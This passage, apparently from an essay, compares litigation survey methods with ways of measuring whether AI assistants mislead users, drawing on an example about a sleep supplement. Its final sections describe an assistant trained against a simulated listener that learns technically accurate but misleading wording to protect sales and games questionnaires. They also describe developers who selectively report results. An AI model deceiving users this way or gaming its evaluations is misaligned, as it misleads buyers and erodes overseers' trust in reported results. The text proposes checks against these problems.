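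Beebe and colleagues argue that weakly held false beliefs shouldn't be enough to win a case, partly because a shopper may correct them after seeing the product in a store. If a court does find against a company, it could order a disclaimer instead of banning the name. Their argument is weaker for a chatbot that shows a button for buying the supplement, since an unsure user may buy before learning more.

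Asking people how confident they are takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but it gives an interested party another choice. Suppose 30% of people who read the misleading supplement answer hold the false belief confidently and another 16% hold it weakly. Among readers of the full answer, the figures are 8% and 10%. The net rate is 28 points if everyone who holds the belief is counted, but 22 if only confident believers are. A developer would prefer 22 and a critic 28. Researchers should choose the main measure in advance and publish the results for every level of confidence.

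### What the safeguards catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and interviewers don't know the sponsor or purpose | Answers meant to please the sponsor, and hints from interviewers | Bias in the design |
| Several coders work separately, without knowing the sponsor or who was in which group | One person's generous reading of the answers | Categories that lead every coder to the same mistake |
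| The expert discloses the questionnaire, the stimuli and the raw answers | Leading questions, doubtful exclusions and miscounts | Surveys that nobody reported |
| The expert discloses all pilots | Wording chosen for its results | Pilots that someone else ran |
| An opposing expert examines the survey | A missing control, the wrong participants or the wrong question | Problems that neither side wants to raise |

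Hiding the sponsor matters because people adjust their answers when they know who is asking. Diamond and colleagues cite a study in which a university and a newspaper got different answers about a mayoral primary on which the newspaper had taken a position. Small clues, such as a letterhead or an unusual order for the "yes" and "no" boxes, also affect answers.

Diamond and colleagues think lawyers can have some role in designing a survey, even though they usually know what result they need, because an expert may need help identifying the legal question. A court can judge the survey questions no matter who suggested them. It can't as easily see what happened during the interviews or the coding of answers, so lawyers should have no part in either.

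A testifying expert may have to disclose a pilot survey that served as a basis for the expert's opinion, but the rules are less clear if a different expert runs the pilot and the lawyer passes on only what was learned from it. Some commentators think lawyers must disclose such work. Registering every survey with a neutral body before collecting any data would be more reliable, because missing results would then be obvious.

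An opposing expert can show that a survey doesn't address the question. IMS Legal Strategies' *Evolve v. Abbott* (2025) describes a survey that asked which characteristics people associated with an infant probiotic, based on anything they had seen or heard. It didn't test any of Abbott's advertising statements and had no control group. The court ruled for Abbott because the survey hadn't asked what messages people took from the advertising. The article comes from the firm that employs Abbott's expert, but the objection is clearly right.

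### Whether opponents look for the truth or only for flaws

An obvious objection to relying on an opponent is that nobody pays the opponent to find the right answer. A hired critic can find a flaw in almost any survey and needn't show that the flaw changed the result. If both sides do this well, the judge may discard two imperfect surveys and rely on intuition, which is roughly what happened in the dispute over the rotting apple advertisement.

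The Elysium case partly supports this complaint. Isaacson also asked people whether they would be less likely to buy the supplement if a particular claim turned out to be untrue. Participants had already answered a question about that claim, which might have made it seem more important, while the control statements, such as that the supplement came in a white container, were new to them. The court wasn't convinced that these differences had affected the answers, but it excluded this part of the survey largely because nobody could tell whether they had.

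A good reply is that Isaacson could easily have prevented the problem by introducing the control statements earlier. It makes sense to put the burden on the survey's designer, who can fix the problem before collecting data. The court in the opinion that Tushnet summarises also didn't accept every objection. For example, it refused to exclude Sowers's survey over the choice of participants, because that affected only how much weight the survey deserved. It did exclude the survey, but because it had already rejected the claims the survey was meant to support.

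Critics would be more useful if they had to repeat a survey with the alleged flaw corrected, as Barilla's expert did by adding more possible meanings. The two sides could also design one survey together. Diamond and colleagues describe a lawsuit with 10,000 plaintiffs in which the two sides wrote a questionnaire together and neutral interviewers administered it, which saved considerable time and money. An AI developer and one of its critics could agree on the control, the questions and the exclusions before either sees any results.

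### Developers testing their own models

A developer that studies its own model usually faces less scrutiny than a survey expert in court. It can choose the topics, the control and when to publish. Outside critics generally have no right to see the raw answers or to question the researchers under oath.

DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation shows how much a developer can publish voluntarily. Some results for Gemini 3 Pro first appeared in its model card (a document describing a new model) and in a separate safety report. Akbulut and colleagues later added the figures on manipulative tactics and detailed results by domain and country. They also published their testing protocols and other materials. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

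A published protocol is valuable because it lets outsiders see choices that affect the results, such as comparing the AI with information cards that were themselves slanted. To check the counting, outsiders would also need the transcripts and every participant's ratings. An ethics committee can't replace these checks, since its main job is to protect participants. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have referred to manipulation or related concepts in their public documents. But a reference in a model card may describe a policy or an automated test, and neither shows what people came to believe.

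In research outside DeepMind, Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments also showed that Gemini 3 Pro can change people's beliefs when instructed to. They weren't a replication of DeepMind's study, because the topics, instructions and comparison were all different. A replication would use DeepMind's protocol and the same version of the model, with new participants and an outside team analysing the answers. The developer would have to keep that version available until the study was finished.

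Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but a weaker reason to withhold data from an experiment, because paid participants can agree to let researchers share their transcripts. To check results from real users, an auditor could work inside the company's systems and publish only totals. The auditor should choose which conversations to examine, because otherwise the company could leave out the worst ones.

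Publishing can also put a company at a disadvantage. A developer that reports that its AI misled 28% of readers looks worse than a competitor that never measured the problem. Regulators and large customers could reduce this disadvantage by treating a missing study as a bad sign when the company could easily have paid for one, as some courts do.

### When the measure becomes a training target

A developer can also use a belief measure to train its model. Suppose the assistant writes several answers about the supplement, and a simulated listener reads each one and says whether the supplement works better than a placebo. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write the kinds of answers that left the listener with accurate beliefs.

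An answer that includes the placebo result would earn the reward. But so might one that says people slept 20 minutes longer "relative to baseline", if the simulated listener knows enough about clinical trials to realise that this isn't a comparison with a placebo. Many people would miss the hint. If the developer also rewards sales, training would tend to favour the hint because it should put off fewer buyers, even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

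A developer might train a model using rewards from a simulated listener, then report a large fall in deception as measured by that same listener. This is weak evidence, and Abdulhai and colleagues' training result has the same weakness. Showing people answers from before and after training would give better evidence. Suppose that false belief falls by 10 percentage points among simulated listeners, but only from 46% to 43% among people. With 1,000 people reading each version, the 3-point fall has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The developer could then rule out a 10-point improvement for people, but couldn't be confident that there had been any improvement.

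Other tests can help explain the gap:

- **Use a different simulated listener.** If the improvement disappears, the assistant has probably learned the quirks of the original one. If it remains, the developer still has to test people, because both listeners may know more about clinical trials than most users do.
- **Edit the answer.** If removing "relative to baseline" changes the simulated listener's belief but not people's, the phrase was helping only the simulation.
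- **Ask about something the reward didn't cover.** An assistant trained to be accurate about effectiveness could become more misleading about safety.

Training on real people's answers would avoid some of these problems, but the assistant could still learn to get good questionnaire results without leaving people better informed. It might mention the placebo result just clearly enough for people to repeat it when asked, while using the rest of its response to persuade them to buy the supplement. The developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of training, such as whether people spend $3 on the supplement.

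Ideally, an outside group would choose the final test questions and keep them secret until training is finished. It should also report the result for every version the developer submits. Otherwise the developer could submit 20 versions and publish only the best score, which would bring back the problem of unreported pilots.
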